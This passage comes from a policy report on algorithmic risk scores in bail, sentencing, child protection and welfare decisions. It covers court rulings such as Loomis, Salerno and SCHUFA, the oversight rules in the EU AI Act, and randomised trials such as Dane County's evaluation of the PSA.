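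The main problem was that the flag concerned a decision judges had already settled. Some ordered a report after every trial, some only in serious cases and some almost never. Nearly half of the judges did not find the reports useful, in part because they could learn the same things by talking to the defendant. A report could also take 60 days or more, and one judge refused to keep someone in jail for eight more weeks on a computer's recommendation. Distrust of algorithms was a secondary reason. One judge said they were "elected to be a judge, not a robot", but a narrow majority supported using risk tools at some stage of a criminal case.

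Many judges also didn't know where the flag was. The pandemic had disrupted the training, and several asked Pruss to show them where it was on the form. One didn't believe that the county used such a tool and called a supervising judge during the interview.

Over half of the judges wanted different information, and no single display would have satisfied them all. Some wanted to know how the tool arrived at its result, and others wanted to know which sentences reduce reoffending. One asked for a plain "high, moderate, or low" rating, one wanted to hear only about low-risk people, and another only about high-risk people.

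State rules still required courts to use the tool in January 2025, and the Pennsylvania Commission on Sentencing still listed it on its website in September 2026. Pruss takes its failure as an argument against risk tools in general, since they cost a great deal and have shown few benefits. Pennsylvania's experience supports a narrower conclusion, because the state attached a vague flag to an action that judges did not value. It is poor evidence about what judges would do with a clear number, or about the effect of hiding one.

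### The trial in Larimer County

Grimon and Mills ran a randomised trial in Larimer County, Colorado, in which child-protection screeners could see an advisory risk score for some reports and not for others. No score triggered a default decision. When screeners had the score, fewer children later needed hospital treatment for injuries.

Injuries treated in hospital are a more convincing outcome than most in the field, because a hospital treats an injured child whether or not anyone investigated the family. An agency that investigates more families will find more maltreatment and may place more children in foster care, so those figures partly measure its own activity.

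Perhaps the score helped because it summarised a family's history and let the screeners focus on what it omitted, such as the details of the latest call. If so, the screeners benefited from the score without necessarily following it, and a manager who judged the tool by how often staff agreed with it would miss that benefit.

The explanation is tentative. Injuries that need hospital treatment are also rare, which makes the size of the effect uncertain, and the trial covered every score level in one county. Still, it shows that an advisory score can do good without a rule requiring anyone to follow it. The results may differ from Virginia's because Larimer's tool resembles Allegheny's, which draws on county records that would take a screener a long time to read, while Virginia's score mostly restated facts the judge already had.

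### Number, label or nothing

Risk labels lead judges to treat people just above and just below a cutoff differently. In Kentucky, the rate of release without money bail differed by about 8 percentage points across the line between low and moderate risk, even before the 2011 law attached any action to the labels. Such a gap may be worth having where a binding band begins, but within the middle band it is arbitrary because no rule justifies it.

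A label also discards information, and it discards more when the band is wider. In the worked example with cut-offs at 22 and 78 percent, "moderate" would describe both a person with a 25 percent risk and one with a 75 percent risk. Judge Williams's complaint that she learns little from middle scores would be fair if the band were narrow, but it would be wrong for a band this wide.

In Agarwal and colleagues' fact-checking experiment, people put in less effort mainly when the AI was confident, and hiding its score made almost no difference in the middle band. Hiding a score makes officials rely on their own information, which might help if they would otherwise defer to the score, but it also prevents them from combining the score with what they know. Larimer's result suggests that combining the two can be valuable.

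The evidence slightly favours showing the number, as a percentage and with a list of the facts behind it. Unlike a rank such as Virginia's, the percentage would tell a judge how likely the predicted outcome is. The list would help Judge Garcia avoid counting someone's age twice. No study here compares all three displays among officials who make real decisions, so an agency should treat the choice as provisional.

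### When discretion adds information and when it adds noise

Suppose, in an invented example, that 100 defendants have the same score. Half have a risk 20 percentage points above the group's average and half have a risk 20 points below it, because of a fact the score leaves out. A judge detains the 50 who seem riskier to her and releases the rest. The example treats a failure and a needless detention as equally bad.

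| Average risk at this score | Loss from releasing all 100 | Loss if the judge sorts everyone correctly | Loss if she sorts at random | Share she must sort correctly to beat releasing everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 30 | 50 | More than 50% |
| 40% | 40 | 30 | 50 | More than 75% |
| 30% | 30 | 30 | 50 | Not possible |

At an average risk of 50 percent, any judge who sorts better than a coin toss does some good. At 40 percent, a judge who correctly sorts 70 percent of people into the riskier and safer halves still does more harm than a rule that releases everyone. At 30 percent, even perfect sorting gains nothing, because the riskier half are only at the break-even risk of 50 percent. So the further the score is from the break-even risk, the better a judge's private information has to be to justify discretion.

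An agency can measure how well its officials sort people the same way it would review overrides, by counting how many of the people they release go on to fail. This works best in the middle band, where judges release many people and the agency can observe the outcomes.

The evidence suggests that how well people sort cases depends on their information, time and incentives. Larimer's screeners had a fresh account of each case as well as a summary of the family's past. The bail judges whom Esthappan interviewed had a few minutes, sometimes no defence lawyer to give them the facts, and reason to fear only one kind of mistake. More time, a lawyer and regular feedback on how released defendants fared might improve the judges' decisions more than any change to how the score is displayed.

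Judges sometimes depart from the score deliberately, for reasons other than risk. Virginia's judges were lenient towards young people because they thought them less to blame, and jailed some low-risk people because there was nowhere else to send them. A failure rate can't settle whether leniency towards the young is right. More treatment places are needed for the low-risk people who were jailed for lack of an alternative.

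## What the law allows a score to decide

American and European law leaves agencies the most freedom at the bottom of the risk scale and the least at the top. People released under a rule have little reason to challenge it. A rule that detains people must comply with constitutional or human-rights law and, in Europe, with data-protection law too.

### Scores in sentencing: Malenchik and Loomis

Anthony Malenchik pleaded guilty in Indiana to receiving stolen property and admitted to being a habitual offender. Probation staff gave him a high score on the LSI-R, a tool that covers criminal record, work, family, drug use and attitudes. The judge mentioned the score and sentenced him to six years, with two suspended.

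In *Anthony Malenchik v. State of Indiana* (2010), the Indiana Supreme Court upheld Malenchik's sentence because the judge had independent reasons for it, including his record and his being on probation at the time. The court held that a score may inform how someone serves a sentence, such as the terms of probation, but may not count as an aggravating or mitigating circumstance, meaning a reason to lengthen or shorten the sentence.

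The court applied the same rule that day to a man with a low score. According to Case Clips' *J.S. v. State* (2010), he argued that the trial judge should have treated the score as a reason for leniency. The justices found nothing wrong with the judge's decision to disregard it.

Both rulings rest mainly on Indiana's sentencing statutes and on the purpose of the LSI-R, whose manual warns that it was never designed to establish "the just penalty". A legislature could rewrite the statutes and choose a different tool, so *Malenchik* does little to stop it from enacting a binding band.

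Wisconsin's Supreme Court based its limits on risk scores on due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure, which a legislature can't repeal. Prosecutors said Eric Loomis drove the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. COMPAS, a commercial risk tool, rated him high risk on all three of its scales, and the judge cited the rating among his reasons for refusing probation. Loomis objected that the company kept its formula secret, that the score described a group and not him, and that it took his sex into account.

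The court rejected all three objections in July 2016, in the opinion published as FindLaw's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, but it restricted how judges may use such scores:

- A score may not determine whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is.
- It may not be the deciding factor in whether someone can live safely under supervision.
- The judge must give other reasons that independently support the sentence.
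- The report containing the score must warn the judge about its weaknesses, including the secret formula and doubts about racial bias.

The trial judge had said that he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS. The court therefore approved the use of a score that, by his account, had not affected the sentence, whereas a binding band is meant to change decisions. The court warned that a score that determined the sentence would "raise due process challenges", and one concurring justice wrote that judges may consider COMPAS but may not rely on it.

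Neither ruling settles whether a legislature could attach a mandatory sentence to a score, because neither court had such a law before it. A state could point out that the US Supreme Court has upheld mandatory sentences, including life without parole for possessing cocaine in *Harmelin v. Michigan* (1991). The best answer is that those sentences punish people for what they did, while one based on a score would add punishment for what similar people tend to do. The Wisconsin court similarly noted that COMPAS identifies high-risk groups, "not a particular high-risk individual".

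*Loomis* lists diverting low-risk people from prison as a proper use of a score, although even then the score cannot be the deciding factor. A presumption of diversion for the low band, which judges could rebut, would therefore fit the ruling better than a presumption of prison for the high band.

Loomis did not claim that using his sex violated equal protection, the constitutional limit on treating groups differently, so the court did not decide that question. A state exposes itself to that claim if it makes a score binding and the score uses sex as a factor. The PSA avoids the problem because it does not use sex.

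### What a court must do before it detains

Defendants awaiting trial have stronger protection than convicted people because the law presumes them innocent. The leading case on pretrial detention is the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Salerno* (1987). Federal prosecutors accused Anthony Salerno of heading the Genovese crime family, and a judge detained him before trial as a danger to others. Salerno argued that the government may not jail people for crimes they have not yet committed.

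The justices disagreed, by six votes to three. They accepted prediction as a ground for detention, without which no high band could be lawful, but they relied heavily on the safeguards in the Bail Reform Act of 1984:

- Prosecutors can seek detention only in certain serious cases.
- The defendant gets a prompt hearing, with a right to have a lawyer, testify, call witnesses and cross-examine the government's.
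- The government must show by clear and convincing evidence that no release conditions would reasonably protect the public.
- The judge must give written findings and reasons.
- The defendant can appeal quickly.

A mandate to detain everyone with a score of 6 would make most of these safeguards pointless, since the judge would have nothing to decide at the hearing. Scheduling a detention hearing by default for everyone with a 6 is much safer legally, because the judge still decides whether to detain them.

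A presumption of detention is harder to assess. For some serious charges, federal law already presumes that no release conditions will be enough, unless the defendant produces evidence to the contrary. The Supreme Court did not rule on that provision in *Salerno*. A presumption based on a score would have the best chance of being upheld if defendants could see the score, correct the facts behind it and offer other evidence, and if the government still had to prove its case.

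A score also addresses only part of what the government must prove. It estimates how likely a new crime is, but the judge must decide whether any conditions, such as a curfew or electronic monitoring, would reduce the danger enough. The judge would still have to decide this even if a score of 6 were right nine times in ten.

The 1984 Act requires clear and convincing evidence of danger but doesn't specify a standard of proof for the risk that someone won't appear, as Berger points out in *The Constitutional Case for Clear and Convincing Evidence in Bail Hearings*. A policy that makes a failure-to-appear score binding would therefore face a vaguer test, at least in federal courts.

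*Salerno* is also a limited guide. The court asked only whether the Act could ever be valid, and it held that the safeguards together were sufficient without deciding which of them the Constitution requires. In dissent, Justice Thurgood Marshall imagined a Congress that found unemployed people responsible for much violent crime and put them all under a night-time curfew. He thought the majority's reasoning would allow it. The curfew resembles a binding high band, because in both, membership of a statistical group determines each person's liberty. The majority's best defence is that the Act required proof of an "identified and articulable threat" from the particular defendant, a requirement that a binding band would remove.

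Prisoners seeking parole have weaker claims because the Constitution does not guarantee parole, so the main objection to Louisiana's rule is its retroactive effect. Reviews and offers of help, like those in REACH VET, raise few of these problems because they do not take away anyone's liberty.

### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

The European Union approaches the same question through data protection law. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or a law authorises the decision and protects the person's rights. A public body will usually need such a law.

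An agency might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the score indicates. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) made that harder in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's ability to repay loans. A woman known as OQ was refused a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score but called the weights a trade secret and said its clients made the actual decisions.

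The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) rejected that defence. The German court had found that a bank almost always refuses a loan when the score is too low. Since the score played "a determining role", producing it was itself an automated decision. Otherwise, the judges reasoned, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score because it would not count as having made a decision, and people could not turn to the bank instead because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

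The CJEU also said that an authorising law must require sound statistical methods and steps to reduce errors, correct inaccurate data and prevent discrimination. The law must also let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and challenge the decision.

The last requirement effectively rules out a strict mandate. A national law could let a high score trigger an automatic refusal, but the person could then ask a human to reconsider it. A score can therefore lawfully set at most a default, with a right of review.

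Automatic approval at the low end also has legal effects, so it needs a legal basis, but the person it favours is unlikely to complain. In the middle band, showing the score is lawful as long as officials really decide. If they refused nearly everyone with a score above some level, that level would become the start of a binding band, whatever the policy called it. A score can therefore be a decision in one band and advice in another. OQ's case illustrates this, because the German court's finding concerned only low scores.

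It is still unclear how heavily officials must rely on a score before the score counts as the decision. Mondaq's *With reference to the judgment of the Court of Justice* raises the question of what the ruling's phrase "draws strongly" means in practice. A bank that refuses almost everyone with a low score clearly meets that test, but Utah's judges would not, because they still set cash bail in most cases where the PSA's recommendation was against it.

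A separate EU directive places a similar restriction on police, prisons and other criminal-justice authorities. The restriction covers decisions that have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them, so automatic release should be easier to defend than automatic detention.

The table gives the likely position at each level of authority. Courts have ruled directly on few of these combinations.

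| Level of authority | Detention before trial in the United States | Significant decisions in the European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Score shown, or recommendation | Allowed | Allowed, unless officials follow it almost every time |
| Default | A default hearing is allowed, but default detention until trial is not | Needs an authorising law if no human considers the case first |
| Presumption | Uncertain, and the defendant needs a real chance to rebut it | Allowed if the official really considers the case |
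| Mandate to release or approve | Allowed if state law permits it | Needs an authorising law with safeguards |
| Mandate to detain or refuse | Detention almost certainly unconstitutional | Unlawful without a right to human intervention |

### Human oversight under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act will add rules about the tools themselves. It classes certain uses as high-risk, including predicting reoffending for the police and deciding who qualifies for public benefits. A 2026 amendment postponed the duties for these uses to 2 December 2027.

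Article 14 requires the maker of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, these overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stay aware that they may rely on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the agency using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

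A mandate fits badly with these duties, and a default fits better, because an official who must follow the score has no authority to oversee it. Even with a default, a screen that shows only "High-risk protocol", as Allegheny County's does, might cause legal problems in Europe, since an overseer can't easily interpret a score she can't see.

Some policies would face a stricter rule, because since February 2025 the Act has banned AI systems that rely solely on a person's profile to predict whether they will commit a crime. The Act may not cover other tools at all, because its definition of AI is not meant to include software that only follows rules written by people. A simple points tally like the PSA's might fall outside the definition, but Article 22 would still apply if the tally decided the case.

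### Britain and India

Britain has loosened its version of Article 22. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose provisions on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, lets an organisation make most significant decisions by computer alone. The organisation must tell the person about the decision and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter restrictions remain for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity.

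A British agency with the power to grant a licence or benefit could therefore make scores binding at both ends of the scale without the special authorising law that an EU agency would need. The right to human intervention still rules out a strict mandate. The Act treats a decision as automated if it lacks "meaningful human involvement", and ministers may specify what counts as meaningful. The data-protection regulator warned in 2020 that a decision does not fall outside the rules just because a human has "rubberstamped" it.

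Bail is different because the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds both Britain and the EU's member states, entitles anyone under arrest to a judge who can order release. In *S.B.C. v United Kingdom* (2001), the European Court of Human Rights ruled against a British law that denied bail to everyone charged with certain grave crimes who already had a conviction for one. That law relied on charges and criminal records, not scores, but a mandate to detain high scorers would have the same defect, because the judge could not release them.

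In India, some judges want to keep scores out of bail decisions entirely. Jha, in *Bail can't be based on probability scores*, reports a speech that the former Chief Justice D. Y. Chandrachud gave on 28 November 2026. He proposed five tests for AI in courts:

- humans keep control of judicial decisions
- courts do not use AI probability scores in matters of personal liberty
- litigants learn when a court uses AI in their case
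- the technology reaches people without digital access
- secure systems protect court data

A tool that fails any test, he said, has no place in the courtroom.

The speech is not law, but Kerala's High Court had already barred its district judges from using AI to reach findings or decisions in 2025. Chandrachud's second test is stricter than *Loomis* because it would exclude even advisory scores. It would also exclude automatic release, which carries much less risk for the defendant than automatic detention. That could do harm in a country with more than 60 million pending cases, a figure given by another speaker at the event. A ban limited to scores that count against the defendant would address most of the concern about liberty and still let courts release low-risk people sooner.

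### When a default becomes a mandate

A Texas case shows how a court can treat a policy that allows overrides on paper when officials hardly ever make them. Harris County, which includes Houston, had a schedule of bail amounts for misdemeanors. State law required an individual decision in each case, and the schedule was not mandatory under local rules.

Officials required defendants to pay the scheduled amount before release about 90 percent of the time. Hearings often lasted seconds, and officials told defendants not to speak. The judges who reviewed these decisions changed the amount or waived the upfront payment in fewer than 1 percent of cases. The trial court called the schedule a "nearly irrebuttable presumption", according to Cato's *Even Poor People Should Be Allowed Make Bail*.

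In *ODonnell v. Harris County* (2018), the Fifth Circuit agreed that this "mechanical application" was unconstitutional. It required the county to notify defendants, let them speak and offer evidence at a hearing within 48 hours of arrest, and have an impartial official explain each decision. It did not require written reasons, because the county arrested more than 50,000 people a year for misdemeanors. In 2023 the court held that federal judges should generally stay out of such disputes, so *ODonnell* is no longer a reliable basis for a lawsuit, but its reasoning is still useful to a designer.

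The 90 percent figure did not prove the violation by itself. If only 1 person in 20 has a circumstance that should change the result, careful officials will follow a good default 95 percent of the time. Wisconsin's corrections department expects its staff to disagree with COMPAS in about 10 percent of cases, which implies a similar rate of agreement, and the *Loomis* court cited that expectation as a safeguard. Harris County differed because nobody there was considering the individual.

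An American court is likely to treat a rarely overridden default as a mandate if the official lacks the time, information or freedom to depart from it. Under the SCHUFA ruling, it matters more how strongly the score determines the outcome, so a low override rate is a greater legal risk for an agency in Europe. In either place, an agency can protect itself by recording what the person said, what the official considered and why the official kept the default. A log of only the final action would not show whether the official had considered the case before agreeing with the score.

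### Green's objection to human oversight

Most of these rules assume that a human who can overrule a score will correct its errors. Green (2022) argues that this assumption is false in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*. He examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human input without defining it precisely.

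He first argues that people are bad at this task. They defer to computers when they should not, and they often reject good advice for bad reasons. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges frequently reject recommendations to release people, and some are harsher towards Black defendants than towards white defendants with the same score.

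Green then argues that oversight rules make matters worse by legitimising bad tools. An agency can answer every complaint about a tool by saying that a human makes the final decision, and can blame that human when something goes wrong. Allegheny County, for example, cited its workers' willingness to use their discretion as a reason to expect few unintended harms from its screening tool.

*Loomis* fits this account well. A concurring justice wrote that the court repeatedly asked the lawyers how COMPAS worked and that "few answers were available". Wisconsin had not yet tested the tool on its own population. The court still allowed it, with written warnings, because judges kept their discretion, though neither the warnings nor the discretion made the score more accurate.

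The best reply is that overseers not only second-guess predictions but also catch wrong entries and wrong scores, as the trial judge in the Mercedes case and Allegheny's screeners did. At a hearing, the defendant and a lawyer can point out such errors. Much of Green's evidence concerns officials who judge an algorithm's output on their own, so it applies less to hearings where the person affected can speak. A hearing also makes someone answerable for the decision, which matters even when the hearing does not improve the average prediction.

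This reply is strong when applied to the hearing that *Salerno* describes, but weak when applied to a five-minute bail call or a clerk who approves refusals in bulk. It also does not answer the second part of Green's argument, because a right to a hearing does not show that the score is any good.

Green would keep human oversight but stop treating it as the main safeguard. An agency would have to justify an algorithm in writing before using it, with evidence that the tool improves decisions and that the planned oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could not use the tool without approval. For a banded policy, the agency would need separate evidence for each band and for the right to override it.

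The evidence step is more important than the approval step. Louisiana's elected legislature approved the parole bar, so approval alone is a weak safeguard against a badly placed cut-off.

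## Testing the policy for consistency, accuracy and fairness

Green would require an agency to show that an algorithm improves decisions before using it. For a banded policy, this means checking whether similar people get more similar decisions, whether fewer decisions are wrong, and whether the mistakes fall more heavily on some groups. A policy can do well on one of these tests and badly on another, as a court that jailed everyone would be consistent but often wrong.

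### Two judges and 100 cases

Suppose a court has 100 defendants: 40 with low scores, 50 with middle scores and 10 with high scores. Judge A is lenient and Judge B is strict. The table uses invented numbers to show how many defendants each judge would release.

| Band | Judge A releases | Judge B releases | Gap without a rule | Gap with binding ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (40 people) | 38 (95%) | 34 (85%) | 4 | 0 |
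| Middle (50 people) | 35 (70%) | 20 (40%) | 15 | 15 |
| High (10 people) | 4 (40%) | 1 (10%) | 3 | 0 |
| All 100 | 77 | 55 | 22 | 15 |

If the court releases everyone in the low band and detains everyone in the high band, Judge A releases 75 people and Judge B releases 60. The gap between them falls from 22 to 15, and all of it now comes from the middle band. The rule applies to half of the cases but removes only about a third of the gap, because the judges already agreed about most people in the low and high bands.

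Even the gap of 15 understates the disagreement, since two judges can release the same number of people but choose different ones. If A and B chose independently in the middle band, they would disagree about 27 of the 50 defendants. A court can measure the actual disagreement by asking two judges to rule separately on the same old files.

The test also needs enough cases. If each judge had heard a different set of 100 similar defendants, chance could easily explain the gaps in the low and high bands, though probably not the gap in the middle band.

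*Judicial Decision Guidelines for Bail* (Goldkamp and Gottfredson, 1984) reports an experiment in Philadelphia in the early 1980s. Sixteen judges were randomly assigned either to use bail guidelines, which combined the seriousness of the charge with the statistical risk of flight or rearrest, or to set bail as usual. Across nearly 2,000 decisions, bail was more consistent and equitable under the guidelines. Judges could depart from the guidelines, so a court may be able to gain some consistency without a mandate. But the experiment involved only one court, and its guidelines used the charge as well as risk.

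### The new gap at the cut-off

Binding rules at the ends of the scale reduce the differences between judges but widen the gap in how people with almost the same score are treated. Suppose Judge A used to release 50 percent of defendants one point below the high cut-off and 46 percent of those one point above it. Under the rule, she still releases 50 percent of the first group but none of the second, so the gap grows from 4 percentage points to 50. If Judge B used to release 15 and 13 percent, her gap grows only from 2 points to 15.

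The new gap is largest for the judge whose decisions the rule changes most, which is the lenient judge at the high cut-off and the strict judge at the low one. A one-point difference may come from a birthday or a wrongly recorded pending charge, so a person on the wrong side of a cut-off can reasonably feel that the rule is arbitrary.

An agency can narrow this gap by placing the cut-off where most judges already do what the rule requires. It can also use a presumption instead of a mandate for the first few scores inside the band. A cheaper safeguard is to have a second person check the record of anyone whose score is within a point of a cut-off.

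### Testing at the cut-off and across judges

An agency can also use the gap to test the policy by comparing its own records of people just above and just below the cut-off, as Albright did for Kentucky. It can do this without changing how it treats anyone.

Comparing people just above and just below a cut-off works for outcomes the agency can observe in both groups, such as days in jail, guilty pleas or whether the person has a job a year later. It does not directly show how people above a detention cut-off would have behaved if released. Those released just below it are a guide, but the judge uses her discretion in that middle band to release the people she considers safest, so their failure rate is probably too low to apply to everyone just above the cut-off.

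The result also holds only near the cut-off. With a coarse score, even people one level apart may differ too much to compare. On New Jersey's new-arrest scale, the share of released people who face a new charge rises by about 10 percentage points per level on average, so people who score 5 and people who score 6 are not nearly identical. The raw points behind the score allow a closer comparison.

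If a court assigns cases at random, comparing judges is a better test of consistency, because any difference between them that is too large for chance comes from the judges. The court can measure this difference in each band before and after it adopts the rule. Rittenhouse and colleagues did something similar for Allegheny's screeners, although those screeners did not get their cases at random.

Comparing lenient and strict judges also reveals some of the missing outcomes, as it did for Rambachan in New York. It cannot reveal outcomes for people whom every judge detains, and under a mandate judges would detain everyone in the high band. An agency should therefore make this comparison before the rule takes effect.

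### What a randomised trial adds

An agency can randomise whether officials see a score, whether a binding rule applies, or which action a band triggers. Each experiment measures a different effect. Showing a judge the score in a random half of her cases measures how it affects her decisions as advice, so it cannot establish how well a binding rule would work.

A trial can measure a change in mistakes even when some outcomes are missing. Suppose a court randomly divides 2,000 defendants into two groups of 1,000, and the judge sees the score for only one group. In each group, some unknown number of people, N, would stay out of trouble if released without bail. The judge releases 500 of them without bail when she doesn't see the score and 520 when she does. The number who needlessly get bail is N − 500 without the score and N − 520 with it. The score prevents 20 needless bail decisions whatever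 N is, although the court still doesn't know how many remain.

This calculation assumes that the score affects defendants only through the judge's decision, and that seeing a score in one case does not change how she decides others. A judge who sees scores in half of her cases may start to apply the same reasoning to the rest, which would hide part of the effect. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses data from Dane County, Wisconsin, to simulate how judges' biases could change a trial's estimated effect. Randomising judges instead of cases, as Philadelphia did, avoids some of these problems but requires many judges.

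Randomising who receives an action shows whether the action helps, which data on the score's accuracy cannot show. *Breaking the Cycle of Incarceration With Targeted Mental Health Outreach* (2025) describes a trial of outreach to people at risk of arrest in Olathe and Overland Park, Kansas. Among people with the highest risk scores, those offered outreach spent nearly 12 fewer days in jail over the following year than those not offered it, who averaged 44 days. If outreach had no effect, a difference this large would occur by chance about 8 percent of the time, so the result is promising but uncertain.

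### The Dane County trial

Dane County ran the first randomised trial of the PSA in a working court, from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. A clerk numbered cases as they arrived, and staff gave the judge the PSA only if the number was even. According to Imai and colleagues, only the clerk knew which numbers were pending, so prosecutors could not steer a case into either group. In even-numbered cases, the judge saw the scores, the facts behind them and a recommendation for or against cash bail.

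Two analyses used interim data on 1,891 first arrests. Imai and colleagues found that the PSA had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on defendants' behaviour. It appeared to make the judge more lenient towards women and stricter towards high-risk men, widening an existing gap between the sexes. It had no substantial effect on racial differences.

In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) tested whether the PSA made the judge more accurate. They counted two kinds of mistake: needless cash bail, and release without cash bail followed by a new arrest. Seeing the PSA raised the judge's agreement with its recommendations by about 5.6 percentage points, from roughly 70 to 75 percent of cases, but did not significantly change how often the judge made either kind of mistake.

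They then estimated what would have happened if the PSA's recommendations had decided every case. The trial had no group decided this way, so they calculated the range of results that fit the data. Following the PSA alone would have led to more needless cash bail than the judge's decisions did, with no clear reduction in the other mistake. Among non-white defendants, the PSA's overall error rate was also significantly higher than the judge's.

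The judge was clearly better than the PSA alone if needless cash bail was at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by a new arrest. Below that ratio, the data did not show which was better. The PSA alone was not clearly better at any ratio from 0.01 to 100. In a draft of the same paper, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) report similar results for missed court dates, with a threshold of 1.63. For new violent arrests, the judge was clearly better at ratios of 0.35 or higher.

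The draft's figures also show why the two ends of the scale need separate tests. Among the 943 cases in which the judge did not see the PSA:

- In 195, the PSA recommended cash bail and the judge released the person without it. A rule that bound the judge to these recommendations would have added 195 cash-bail decisions. Since the judge released these people, the trial recorded how they behaved.
- In 89, the PSA recommended against cash bail and the judge set it anyway. A rule that bound only these recommendations would have removed 89 cash-bail decisions. The trial could not show how those people would have behaved without bail.

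The trial is therefore much stronger evidence against binding the PSA's harsh recommendations than against binding its lenient ones.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also looked for the cases in which a judge should follow the PSA. The best rule they found was to follow it only when the scores for missed court dates and new arrests were both relatively high and the violence flag was present. This fits the argument for binding only extreme scores, but the guaranteed gain was only about 4 fewer mistakes per 1,000 cases.

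These results seem to conflict with Angelova and colleagues' finding that an algorithm beat about 90 percent of judges. But they compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, while the Dane County analysis used the county's own cut-offs. Those cut-offs led to a recommendation of cash bail in about 36 percent of the cases where the judge did not see the PSA, but the judge set it in only 25 percent of them. The PSA's poor performance may therefore reflect cut-offs that were too harsh as well as a weak score.

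Ben-Michael and colleagues ran the same test on Llama 3, an open language model from 2024, giving it the same facts that the PSA uses. Llama 3 would also have imposed more needless cash bail than the judge did. This is weak evidence about newer models, or about any model that can read the police account.

*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports the final results, which cover the full 30 months of cases and a two-year follow-up. Judges' decisions shifted modestly towards the PSA's recommendations. Among people with a new-arrest score of 5, for example, 45 percent avoided cash bail when the judge had the PSA, compared with 58 percent when the judge did not. But 28 percent of all defendants in the PSA group were arrested again, compared with 27 percent in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to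 chance. Missed court dates, violent arrests, days in jail and racial fairness also did not change significantly.

Griffin and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. The PSA did not separate risky from safe defendants well in Dane County, where people with different failure-to-appear scores missed court at surprisingly similar rates. Cash bail also seemed to deter few people. Only about 5 percent of defendants would have failed without bail but not with it, so even a perfect score could have improved outcomes only slightly. A county that finds this should look for a better action before it adjusts its cut-offs.

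In Utah, by contrast, judges were harsher than the PSA recommended. Imai and colleagues found that whether the PSA helped these judges depended on how harms were weighted, and that it looked better as the harm of cash bail was given more weight. An agency therefore needs to compare its own officials' decisions with the proposed rule before it relies on another county's trial.

### Drift

A score that works when an agency adopts it can become less accurate as policing, court practice or the population changes. A score developed elsewhere can also fail when an agency starts using it. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* cites the Epic Sepsis Model, which hospitals use to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In an outside test, the model missed 67 percent of patients with sepsis, even though it produced alerts for 18 percent of all hospital patients.

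An agency should check each score separately. *Local validation of the Public Safety Assessment in Pennington County, South Dakota* (Zottola, Desmarais and Chen, 2025) recommends that the county limit its use of the failure-to-appear score in decisions about services. It also advises the county to clarify its override procedures and repeat the test with a more representative sample.

Small changes in the failure rate may be due to chance. If 400 people just inside the low band are released each year and the agency expects 10 percent to fail, a rate between about 7 and 13 percent would not be unusual, but a rate of 15 percent would be a reason to act.

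A useful action can also make an accurate score look wrong. Suppose a group has a 30 percent risk of missing court, and text reminders reduce the rate to 20 percent. The score now appears to overestimate the risk by 10 percentage points. If the agency lowers the score and stops sending reminders, the rate will return to 30 percent. The agency should therefore record which action each person received and compare scores with outcomes among people who received the same action.

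### Manipulated scores

People who enter the data may change an answer to move someone across a cut-off. *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2011) documents this in Colombia, where the government used a poverty score to decide which households qualified for welfare programmes. After local officials learned the formula, many more households scored just on the qualifying side of the cut-off than just on the other side.

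The same check works for any risk score. Suppose 100 people a year received each raw score from 11 to 14 before a rule required detention at 14 or above. If the next year's counts are 100, 100, 140 and 60, staff may have moved about 40 people below the cut-off. The comparison with earlier years matters because points-based scores often cluster naturally, especially when some answers add two points at once.

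Moving the cut-off would probably just move the cluster. The agency should instead rescore a random sample from the original records and have someone with no stake in the decision enter the data. Keeping the formula secret might make manipulation harder, but it would also prevent defendants from finding mistakes.

An agency can also change the tool itself, as ICE did when it removed the option to recommend release. ABA Journal's *ICE risk assessment tool now only recommends 'detain'* reports that the Department of Homeland Security said it made the change to bring the software into line with an executive order. *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* used the suddenness of the change to estimate its effect, and found that releases fell from about 10 percent of all decisions to about 5 percent. This is stronger evidence that the software affected releases than the fall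 in New York alone. An outside reviewer should therefore have a dated record of every change to the formula, the cut-offs and the recommended actions.

### Error rates by group and overrides

Even a calibrated score can produce error rates that differ between groups. Suppose that in two groups of 1,000 people, those who score above the high cut-off have a 60 percent risk and those below it have a 10 percent risk, but more people in Group Y score above the cut-off.

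| | Group X | Group Y |
|---|---|---|
| People above the cut-off | 200 | 400 |
| Of these, people who would not fail | 80 (40%) | 160 (40%) |
| Everyone in the group who would not fail | 800 | 700 |
| Share of those people whom the rule would detain | 10% | 23% |

Among people above the cut-off, the error rate is 40 percent in both groups. But someone who would not fail is more than twice as likely to be detained if they belong to Group Y. The agency should report both rates, because either one alone could hide a problem. Using different cut-offs for the two groups could equalise the second rate, but it would treat people with the same risk differently and invite a legal challenge.

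If the agency detains everyone in the high band, it can't observe either rate there. It could leave a random share of the band, perhaps one person in ten, to a judge's discretion. This is easier to defend than detaining people for the sake of an experiment, because it gives the hold-out group a chance of release that the rule would deny them.

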